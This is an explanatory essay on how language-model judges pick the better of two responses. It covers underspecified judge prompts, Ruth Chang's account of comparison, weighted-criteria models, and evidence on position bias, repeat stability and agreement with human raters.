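# Language-model judges asked which response is better

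## The question put to the judge and what "better" leaves open

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to evaluate responses, usually from other language models. In the most common arrangement, the judge receives a user's request and two responses, then returns a verdict of A, B or, if the prompt allows it, a tie. Developers turned to such judges because open-ended requests have no answer key. A short program cannot determine which of two blog posts about a trip to Hawaii is better, and paying people to read both is slow and costly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and other researchers still use their prompt.

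Many judge prompts don't define "better". A holistic pairwise prompt asks which of two responses is better overall, with at most a loose list of criteria, so the judge has to supply the standard. Researchers disagree about what that standard is. Some think the judge applies much the same standard as human raters, but more consistently. Others think it applies its own, with priorities that nobody wrote down. A third possibility is that for some pairs there may be no fact about which response is better until someone specifies what the response is for, so a judge that names a winner is choosing arbitrarily. Each account could be right about different pairs, which is part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

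### One call, step by step

A call to the judge begins with a template. The template in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) contains a preamble describing the task, a few optional worked examples, the text to be judged with its two candidate responses, and a closing string such as "Preferred Response=". The judge's verdict is the text it produces after that string.

The developer can read that verdict from the judge's written output. Zheng and colleagues had the judge write a short explanation and end with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A script looks for the letter but sometimes doesn't find one. In one of their tests, two of the three judges returned badly formatted output in up to 3.8% of cases.

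Lee and colleagues read the verdict from probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and they looked only at the tokens "1" and "2". Rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives

p(1) = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2")).

If a judge gave "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, with the rest spread over other tokens, the label would be 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. This "soft" label shows how strongly the judge favored one response, which a single answer does not. In some runs, Lee and colleagues combined the two methods by having the judge write out its reasoning, pasting that reasoning back into the prompt, and then reading the probabilities.

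Most careful users run each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, because judges tend to favour a response for where it appears in the prompt (position bias). Lee and colleagues averaged the probability distributions from the two runs. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same response won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. A recorded tie can therefore mean either that the judge rated the responses equal or that its verdict changed with their order.

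A developer could instead have the judge score each response alone, say from 1 to 10, but many responses then get the same score. In the experiments in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about twenty distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked which of the two responses was better, the same judge almost always picked one, and its choices on pairs that had tied carried real information about quality. That information is a good reason to prefer pairwise prompts, but they also tend to yield a strict verdict, one that names a winner, even when the responses differ little.

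### Ranking models and labelling training data

Developers use judges' verdicts in two different ways, one of which is to rank models. For AlpacaEval's leaderboard, for instance, each model responded to the same set of instructions, and a judge compared its responses with those of a single reference model, an older OpenAI system called Davinci003. The leaderboard ranked models by win rate, the share of comparisons each model won.

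The other use is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use those preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. Lee and colleagues replaced the people with a judge, whose labels are called AI feedback, the "AIF" in their paper's title. Their reward model learned to score the two responses so that the gap between the scores matched the judge's soft label. A 0.6 to 0.4 preference therefore led to a smaller gap than a 0.9 to 0.1 preference. They estimated the cost at about $0.06 per labelled pair, including the second run in swapped order, compared with roughly $0.67 for a human label at the prices of the time.

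The harm from leaving "better" undefined depends on how the verdicts are used. A leaderboard averages many verdicts, so a judge's odd choices on single pairs will largely cancel out if they don't favour the same kind of response. A consistent bias will not cancel out, whether the verdicts are used for a leaderboard or for training. In training, the bias also spreads, because the reward model generalises from the labelled pairs to responses the judge never saw.

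### How much real prompts specify

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the simplest wording in the literature, "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B", as an example of what to avoid. Lee and colleagues used similar wording in their own work. In their "Base" preamble for summaries, they told the judge it was an expert rater and asked it to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". For general dialogue, they named two values, asking for "the most helpful and honest response". That wording doesn't specify which response to choose when the more helpful one is less honest.

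The AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces in full, is longer but not much more definite. It tells the judge that its choices will feed a leaderboard of "the most accurate and human-preferred answers", asks for "the best output from a human perspective", and mentions "quality and relevance". The judge may answer only with m or M, the labels of the two models, so it cannot declare a tie. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the same wording in its experiments, citing the prompt's good correlation with human judges. The phrase "from a human perspective" narrows the criterion but doesn't specify which humans or what they wanted the answer for.

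Zheng and colleagues wrote their prompt for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They tell the judge to pick the assistant that follows the instructions and answers the question better, considering "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The factors have no weights, and "such as" allows others. Helpfulness and accuracy are listed separately, though accuracy is presumably a good part of what makes an answer helpful. Later in the prompt, they tell the judge not to let length influence the verdict, although depth and detail usually take words. The same list and length warning appear three years later in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026).

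Some prompts define their terms. One version of the Chatbot Arena prompt, given in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), has the judge write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. It then defines "helpful" as correctly responding to the prompt or following its instructions, and "concise" as clear and not verbose. Creativity counts "when needed". A closely related prompt for the Arena-Hard benchmark appears in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). The definitions are useful, but they give no rule for choosing between a response that is complete but wordy and one that is concise but missing a step. Lee and colleagues' "Detailed" preamble has a similar gap. It gives a paragraph each to coherence, accuracy and coverage, then adds "overall quality", which may include "others you feel are important".

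At the detailed end of the range, *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) uses a prompt for comparing answers about legal documents. The prompt lists five criteria "in order of importance", from factual correctness down to clarity. An answer with a wrong fact loses to one whose facts are all right, regardless of the other criteria. If neither answer is meaningfully better, the judge is to return a tie. The ranking still doesn't settle whether a slight lead in completeness should beat a large lead in specificity.

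Human judges also get loose instructions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the website where Zheng and colleagues collected human votes, asked two anonymous models a question and voted according to their personal preferences. Lee and colleagues asked their human evaluators to rank responses in order of quality, without ties. But a website visitor who wrote the question knows what the answer is for, and can judge which response is better for that purpose even if the instructions don't mention it. A hired rater or a model judge has to infer the purpose from the text.

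### Better in what respect?

The philosopher Ruth Chang analysed this gap while working on how people can choose between very different goods. In her *Introduction* to the 1997 collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, she argued that "better than" is strictly a relation among three things, though it looks like a relation between two. Its full form is "x is better than y with respect to V", where V is some value. She used "value" broadly, for any consideration that allows a meaningful evaluative comparison, so cruelty and efficiency qualify along with beauty.

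Chang's example is the claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, an old children's game. Philosophy may be better as a way of gaining understanding and worse as a way of relaxing or of training hand and eye. She held that we do not fully understand the claim until we know which of these the speaker had in mind. She compared "better than" with "greater than". One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it makes no sense to call it simply "greater".

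Chang called V the covering value of the comparison. Most covering values have parts, which she called contributory values. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality, clarity of thought and insight. Musical talent includes delightful phrasing, but a competition judge can't justify giving one pianist the prize for her phrasing if the other is more talented overall. Accuracy is likewise a contributory value of helpfulness, so the more accurate of two responses may be less helpful.

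In her Oxford thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) added that a covering value consists of its parts and how much each part contributes. If sensitivity to history mattered more than originality, she wrote, we would be talking about some value other than philosophical talent. So if two judges both aim at "helpfulness", but one puts accuracy far above friendliness and the other does the reverse, they are applying two different covering values under the same name.

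Some might deny that "better" needs a V and hold that certain things are better simpliciter, that is, without qualification. The thesis considers several ways of defending this idea. A monist, who thinks that all value comes down to one thing such as happiness, can say that the respect need not be stated because there is only one. Chang replied that this is still a respect, though a privileged one, and that "tastier" and "morally better" would still mean different things even if both finally reduced to happiness. A subjectivist, who thinks that being better consists in being preferred, can say that people just prefer things. Chang answered that betterness has to be consistent, and that only preferences in a common respect can be consistent or inconsistent. Suppose I prefer skiing to hiking because it is more fun, hiking to the Bahamas because it is cheaper, and the Bahamas to skiing because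 they are more exotic. These preferences seem circular, but harmlessly so, because the respect changes at each step.

A third defence appeals to comparisons "all things considered", which are ordinary even though the phrase does not seem to name a value. Chang agreed that it does not name one. She called it schematic, a placeholder whose content comes from the situation, such as philosophical talent when a department is hiring, or perhaps nutrition when someone is choosing lunch. "Overall" in a judge prompt works the same way. The judge is asked to combine the relevant considerations, but what they are and how much each matters must come from elsewhere.

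I find Chang's case convincing as an account of what comparisons mean. But the reply to the monist concedes that leaving the value out of the sentence would do no harm if everyone involved knew that one value was always intended. A developer might likewise argue that "better" in a judge prompt obviously means "what users would prefer". The disagreement affects how we read conflicting verdicts. If "better" is complete as it stands, then when two judges name different winners, at least one has made a mistake. On Chang's account, both may be correct because they may have answered different questions.

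### What context can supply

The covering value is often implicit in the context of utterance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007). In Chang's example, the choice between two philosophers depends on talent if the aim is to fill a teaching post, and on dress sense if the aim is to award the title of "Nattiest Philosopher".

For a judge, the context is mainly the user's request, which is often enough to show what "better" means. If the user asks for 17 times 23, correctness is what matters. If the user asks for a one-sentence summary, a page-long response fails. For mathematics and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues cut the list of factors to correctness and helpfulness. This was sensible because some values do not apply to some things at all. Chang's example is asking whether a fried egg or the number nine is more beautiful to listen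 to. It is almost as hard to say which of two multiplications is more creative.

Context helps less when a request could serve several purposes. "How do I boil an egg?" might come from someone standing over a pan or from someone learning to cook who wants to know why the shell cracks. Even when the purpose is clear, the priorities may not be. A beginner wants both detail and a response short enough to follow, and the judge can't tell from the request alone how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

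The separate qualities in such cases can still be parts of one covering value, which Chang tests for by looking at extreme pairs. We readily agree that saving a stranger from severe trauma is better than sparing oneself a small inconvenience, even though the first act has mostly moral merit and the second mostly prudential merit. So some value, perhaps one without a name, must include both. The same test works on responses. A safe recipe with a spelling mistake is better than a beautifully written one that leaves the chicken raw, and hardly anyone will need to ask in what respect. "Helpfulness" is therefore more than an empty word. But agreement about extreme pairs doesn't settle which of two decent responses with different strengths is better, and developers often need a judge for exactly those pairs.

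### A model with weights

A little arithmetic shows what is missing in the middle. Take a few criteria, a criterion being a single named quality on which responses are compared. For each one, record the difference d between the responses: +1 if A is ahead, −1 if B is ahead, 0 if they are level. Give each criterion a weight w for how much it counts. Then multiply and add:

w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

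If the total is positive, A wins; if it is negative, B wins; zero is a tie.

Suppose the egg question gets two responses. A gives the time and tells the user to cool the egg in cold water. B gives the same time and also covers egg size, altitude, cracking and peeling. Both are entirely correct. With the criteria in the order correctness, detail, brevity, the differences are d = (0, −1, +1).

| Weights (correctness, detail, brevity) | Calculation | Winner |
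|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 | B |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1 | A |

Two raters using these weights would agree on every fact in the case, and both would give correctness half the total weight. They would still choose different winners, because the responses are equally correct and the raters disagree about whether detail matters more than brevity. A prompt that lists all three criteria without weights is compatible with either verdict.

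For other pairs, the winner is the same under both sets of weights. If B had the boiling time wrong, the differences would be (+1, −1, +1) and A would win by 0.4 under one set and 0.6 under the other. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turned this contrast into a test. They calculated the lowest and highest totals possible under the weightings that a set of instructions permits. The instructions support a strict verdict only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. For the original egg pair, suppose the instructions fix correctness at 0.5 and require at least 0.1 for each of the others. The total can then range from −0.3 to +0.3, so the instructions don't support a verdict for either response. Their own example is a question about getting to campus. One response gives two routes and their costs, and the other gives a single brief recommendation. One permitted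 weighting favours the first response by 0.70 to 0.30, and another favours the second by the same margin.

The arithmetic can also run backwards, from verdicts to weights. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, collected many overall verdicts from each judge, along with its comparisons of the same pairs on single qualities, and looked for the weights that best predicted the verdicts. They used a graded version of the rule, in which the probability that the judge picks A is

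σ(b + w·d).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and b is a constant lean toward A. With b at zero, a total of −0.1 gives A a 47.5% chance. The fitted weights do not have to sum to one, and their overall size reflects how decisively the judge responds to differences. If all of them were ten times larger, A's chance in the same pair would be about 27%. When the prompt states no priorities, the pattern of fitted weights is the judge's implicit standard. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe how a judge behaves. They are not evidence that the model internally computes a weighted sum.

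There are also philosophical reasons not to take the sum too literally. Every total is positive, negative or zero, so the model cannot represent parity, a relation Chang proposed for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her thesis also contains a more general objection. In a weighted sum, each quality makes the same contribution whatever accompanies it, and Chang thought this false of nearly every value worth discussing. She suggested that adding Kant's originality to the other gifts of his lesser contemporary Fichte would transform Fichte, while the same originality adds less to Kant, who is formidable without it. The same is true of responses. Extra detail improves a correct answer about boiling eggs and does little for one with the wrong boiling time, yet a fixed weight of 0.3 adds the same amount to both totals.

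Chang's remedy was to turn one item into the other by changing one quality at a time, judge each change in light of the qualities held fixed, and add up those differences instead. This is hard to do with text because qualities tend to change together. A more detailed response, for example, is nearly always longer. If detail and brevity always moved in exactly opposite directions, as they do in the egg pair, we could not work out the two weights separately from any number of verdicts, only which was larger and by how much.

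## The case that a model judge is steadier than human raters

If a company hires people to label a million pairs of responses, each rater will weigh the qualities of a response differently. For the egg question, half of them might value detail over brevity and half the opposite, so the label would depend on which rater got that pair. Some raters will be tired, and some will vote before they finish reading. A model judge gets the same prompt every time and doesn't tire. If its priorities stay the same, it will pick the same winner for the egg pair on the first call and the millionth. On this view, the lack of a definition of "better" matters little, because the judge has learned a sensible reading of the word from human text and preferences, and applying one sensible reading throughout gives more consistent labels than mixing many.

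Careful reading also takes time, so human raters are likely to rush. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that graduate-level annotators took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers varied widely in quality, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written all of them. The paper estimates that the 19,500 judgments needed for its benchmark, SAGE, would take human experts about 100 days and cost about $82,000, while a cheap model would take under an hour and cost less than $7.

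Human votes may be less firm than they look. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right the first time.

### Four things called consistency

Someone who calls a judge consistent may mean any of four things:

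- It gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt again.
- It picks the same response when the two responses swap places.
- It agrees with other model judges.
- It agrees with people.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A judge that always picks the response shown first gives the same answer whenever a pair is repeated, and it agrees on every pair with a second judge that has the same habit. But swapping the responses always reverses its choice, and when their order is random, it matches a human's choice only half the time. A judge that chooses at random has no preference for either position, but it contradicts itself on half of all repeats. A judge that always picks the shorter response passes both the repeat test and the swap test, but may still disagree with most people. A judge that usually agrees with people can still fail the other tests, because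 it can match the majority on all the easy pairs and guess on the hard ones.

Real systems can also be consistent in one way but not in another. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They repeated their verdicts more reliably than language-model judges from 2026. But all eight changed verdicts when the responses swapped places, which the 2026 language models hardly did.

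Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority vote of 17 judges differed from the reference label about 34% of the time on Chatbot Arena data. They warn that models with overlapping training data and similar preference training may agree for the same wrong reason. Some of the 34% may not be judge error, since the Arena's labels come from visitors' votes and visitors also disagree with each other.

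Agreement figures can also depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave the same verdict on only 30.5% of pairs in one comparison, but the figure rose to 86.5% when a tie from either judge counted as agreement.

### How often judges and people agree

The best-known evidence for the steadiness view comes from Zheng and colleagues. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, and had GPT-4 judge the pairs in both orders. Their measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, give the same verdict on a random question. For the first turn of each conversation, they found:

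| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The first row counts a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses. The second row excludes those cases and ordinary ties, leaving 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The widely quoted 85% therefore applies only to pairs where GPT-4 picked the same response in both orders and the person also picked a winner. On the second turn with ties included, two people agreed 67% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and a person.

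A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it is steady and close to the majority view. Suppose 90% of raters favour the same response on every pair. Two random raters then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random rater 90% of the time. Since people actually agreed with each other 81% of the time, a judge that always followed the majority could have agreed with them at most about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is therefore decent evidence that, on the pairs it decided, its choices were near the common view and varied less than those of individual raters.

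Other figures for people are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites 66% agreement between annotators in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that gathered human preferences. The paper also reports a test in which 20 graduate-level students compared answers to 50 questions from each half of SAGE. In the easy half, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard half, a single model wrote all six. Two students comparing the same answers agreed on 85.5% of easy pairs and 66.8% of hard ones. They saw the answers in opposite orders, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

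Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026 on MT-Bench. Excluding pairs that people had called ties, each judge matched between 79% and 85% of the human labels. GPT-4 did at least as well in 2023, although its score was helped by leaving out verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The same 21 judges varied widely in accuracy on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. If newer judges are much better at recognising a correct answer but no better at predicting a person's preference, disagreement among people probably limits how often a judge can match their labels.

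They also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from chance. On MT-Bench, kappa ran from 0.38 to 0.51, and Norman and colleagues attribute the drop from figures near 85% to the chance correction. The correction can't explain all of it. With a chance rate of one third, 85% becomes 0.77. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. Most of the gap is probably due to ties.

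Model judges often call few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries from the Arena. When both GPT-4.1 and the human voter named a winner, they agreed in 2,298 of 3,400 cases (68%). Zheng and colleagues had reported 87% agreement for GPT-4 on earlier Arena votes, but only for verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. In their MT-Bench data, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

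### Measuring position bias

Running each pair in both orders, as careful users do, also measures a judge's position bias in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes, and the net lean is how far the judge favours one slot overall.

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts with no ties.

| | Same response wins twice | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Flip rate | Verdicts for first slot |
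|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 120 of 200 |
| Judge Y | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 100 of 200 |

Each of the 80 steady pairs adds one verdict for each slot, so only the flipped pairs can tilt the total. Judge X picks the first slot 60% of the time, a lean of 10 percentage points. Judge Y has no lean, though it changes its mind just as often. If f is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and s the share on which the second does, then

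flip rate = f + s, and net lean = (f − s) / 2.

A researcher who reports only the lean would call Judge Y unbiased. Its flips might be noise, or order might matter in opposite directions on different pairs. Repeating the calls without swapping the order helps distinguish the two. Lukassen and colleagues calculate the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change after a swap minus the share that change on a repeat. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 9% on a repeat, the excess is 3 points. They call it a bias only when the lower end of the excess's 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

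Early judges did badly when the order of the answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had generated to the same question. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, favoured the first slot on 30% and the second on 5%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on 23.8% and favoured the first slot on 75%. But on the Arena pairs where each judge picked a winner and kept it after the swap, the two agreed 95% of the time.

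The same-model test was deliberately hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of pairs. Its consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on mathematics and coding, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that the order of the answers could change which model ranked higher. With GPT-4 as the judge, the open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 23.8% when they came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict less often when the two responses differed more in quality.

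### Order effects in newer judges

Norman and colleagues measured repeat reliability, order flips and agreement with people on the same benchmark, so the three can be compared for each judge. The table gives figures for MT-Bench, with repeat reliability measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 means perfect agreement between runs.

| Judge | Repeat reliability | Flip rate | Lean score | Kappa with people |
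|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 | 0.406 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 | 0.430 |

Qwen 3 8B had the best repeat reliability of the 17 judges tested for it and also the highest flip rate. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often but had hardly any lean, much like Judge Y. Its poor repeat reliability suggests that many of its flips were noise. The lean scores come from separate runs that allowed ties, so they don't exactly follow the formula for Judges X and Y.

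Judges usually flipped more often on harder material. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell to about 2%. Norman and colleagues suppressed most models' built-in reasoning, and judges that reason at length might do better.

Judges also differ in which slot they favour. The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It favoured the second slot on 794 of them and the first on one, and the rest followed no clear pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and favoured the second slot on 68 and the first on 38. A correction based on one judge's lean could therefore make another judge worse.

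Some researchers report that position bias has nearly disappeared, but judges can still change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls this position sensitivity and distinguishes it from position bias, which is a lean toward one slot. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found leans of at most 0.04, but this is an unusually easy test because a judge can see that the answers match and call a tie. When Soumik swapped the order of real MT-Bench pairs and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of them.

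Lukassen and colleagues have the most recent evidence, from judges including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that the order of the responses hardly matters for these judges, which is a change from 2023. The finding comes from 439 questions in public training sets, each with a pair of responses, one already marked as preferred. If most of those pairs have a clear winner, the finding may not hold for closer ones.

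*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests judges on SAGE, which includes close pairs by design. It counts a pair as unstable if swapping the order of the two responses changes the judge's preference, even from a win to a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of the 13 general-purpose judges, was unstable on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, compared with 14.3% and 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

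Seven of the 13 judges were steadier than the students on the easy pairs, where the students' figure was 14.5%. Only three were steadier on the hard pairs, where the students' figure was 33.2%, and one of those three was ahead by just a tenth of a point. This is a weak result for the judges because the comparison favoured them. Each judge only had to agree with itself, while each student had to agree with someone else. No student saw the same pair in both orders, so the study doesn't measure how steady one careful person would be. The comparison does match the practical choice between one model and a pool of raters, and on the hard pairs the pool was steadier than most of the models tested in 2025.

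Vagueness about "better" can't explain all of this instability. The judges in *FiRE* (2026) compared translations on one named quality at a time, yet about a third of their English-to-Chinese verdicts depended on the order. On average, verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped 65.6% of the time for faithfulness, 67.4% for fluency and 65.6% for consistency of style.

### The same prompt, sent again

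A language model normally chooses each token with some randomness, controlled by a number called the temperature. At temperature zero it should always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same verdict. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by fixing four judges' versions, setting the temperature to zero and running every comparison ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each comparison on the Arena-Hard benchmark ten times, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from coin tosses. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.13% disagreement, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari suspects that the cloud servers cause the disagreement, because rounding in parallel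 arithmetic and the mix of other users' requests can slightly alter a model's calculations, but did not test this. Some answers may also have been stored copies of earlier replies, in which case the true rates are higher.

Ayyagari showed the reference answer first in every comparison of the main experiment, so a judge with a strong preference for one position would have looked perfectly steady. Haiku may have such a preference, since its flips in *BayesJudge* were one-sided. But in a smaller test with the order reversed, Haiku picked the same overall winner between two Gemini models of unequal strength.

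The noise mostly averaged out in the rankings. No model's overall win or loss against the reference changed between runs, and each judge kept the same model in first place. Middle rankings were less stable, and with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed between at least half of all pairs of runs. Changing the judge affected the rankings more than rerunning the same one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, though answers cut off by a length limit may have contributed.

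### What averaging over both orders removes

The weighted model from the previous section helps explain what swapping can fix. Let s be a response's weighted advantage over its rival, and b the judge's lean toward the first slot. The judge picks the response with probability σ(s + b) when it comes first and σ(s − b) when it comes second. With s = 0.5 and b = 1, these probabilities are 0.82 and 0.38, and their average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 a judge with no lean would give. If b rises to 3, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.52. Averaging the probabilities therefore keeps the right response ahead, but a strong lean makes a real preference look like near-indifference. Averaging the log-odds (the quantities inside σ) recovers s exactly, provided the lean is equal and opposite in the two orders.

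A model judge might not be steadier than human raters, even when its verdicts are averaged over both orders of the two responses. A judge that uses the first answer as the standard for the second may give more weight to detail in one order than in the other, so the average mixes two standards. Averaging also reduces the random variation between repeated judgments without removing it, and it doesn't correct a preference that is the same in both orders, such as one for long answers.

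Putting the responses in random order takes fewer calls, only one per pair. Over many comparisons, a constant bias toward one position then doesn't favor any particular model, but each label may still depend on the order.

Recording a tie whenever the two orders conflict has a different drawback. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the two verdicts then pick opposite responses, so if one response is better, exactly one verdict is right. A single call in random order would be right half the time on such pairs, while a tie is never right. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other superficially appealing, Soumik found that the tie rule cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. On MT-Bench, where human raters often call ties themselves, the same rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%.

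Even a judge with no order effects and no repeat noise would lose information about how much people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the short answer about eggs and 40 prefer the long one. Each person may be correctly applying a settled standard, in which case the split accurately reflects what readers want. A perfectly steady judge would pick the same answer all 100 times. A soft label of 0.6 could preserve the split, but only if the judge's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each answer, and a judge can pass every repeat and swap test even when they don't match.

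## The case that a model judge applies an unstated standard of its own

If two judges each repeat their own verdicts reliably but disagree with each other, random variation can't explain most of the disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes such judges and suggests that the choice of judge may distort a benchmark more than the noise within any one judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured both kinds of variation on the same scale. The standard deviation was about 0.05 when one judge scored the same output ten times, and 0.10 to 0.22 across three different judges. Part of that gap is leniency, since one judge averaged 0.898 for faithfulness and another 0.823. But a lenient judge scores both responses in a pair generously, so leniency alone wouldn't make two judges pick different winners.

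A judge that gets the egg pair without criteria must still favour either detail or brevity, and its training determines which. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Style Outweighs Substance* that no judge can choose between two responses without some disposition to favour one kind over another. They call this disposition explicit bias if it comes from the prompt and implicit bias if the judge already has it. On this view, a judge's verdicts follow a standard that nobody wrote down and that the developer using them may not know.

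Supporting this view requires evidence that a judge's priorities are stable and differ from those of other judges and of people. The evidence must also rule out the simpler explanation that judges disagree about the responses themselves, for example about which one is accurate.

### Noticing a quality and caring about it

Cao and colleagues designed JudgeProfile to separate the two explanations. They use "perception" for how a judge compares two responses on a single quality, and "prioritization" for how much importance it gives each quality. Two judges might disagree about which egg response is more detailed, or they might agree about that but disagree about how important detail is.

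Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and ran 21 judges on them, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge gave an overall verdict on each pair. In separate calls, it also said which response had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The judges made each of these comparisons with the responses in both orders, a total of 182.7 million calls, and a comparison counted only if the judge named the same response both times.

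One pair contained two plans for a home workout. All 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found plan A more insightful, yet eight judges preferred plan A and eleven preferred plan B.

When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Both figures exclude two small models that chose the response shown second about 80% of the time. Including them lowers the agreement between judges with different winners to 83.6%.

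The high agreement on qualities depends heavily on counting only comparisons that came out the same in both orders. When two judges picked different winners, both had a usable comparison for only about 22% of the qualities, and the discarded ones presumably include most of the close calls. The overall verdicts were not filtered this way, because they came from one order only. When the researchers used a single reading instead, judges agreed on 76.5% of quality comparisons and 76.7% of overall verdicts, so the difference disappeared. These results support the conclusion that judges often pick different winners despite agreeing about the qualities on which both have a firm view, but not that they agree more about qualities in general than about winners.

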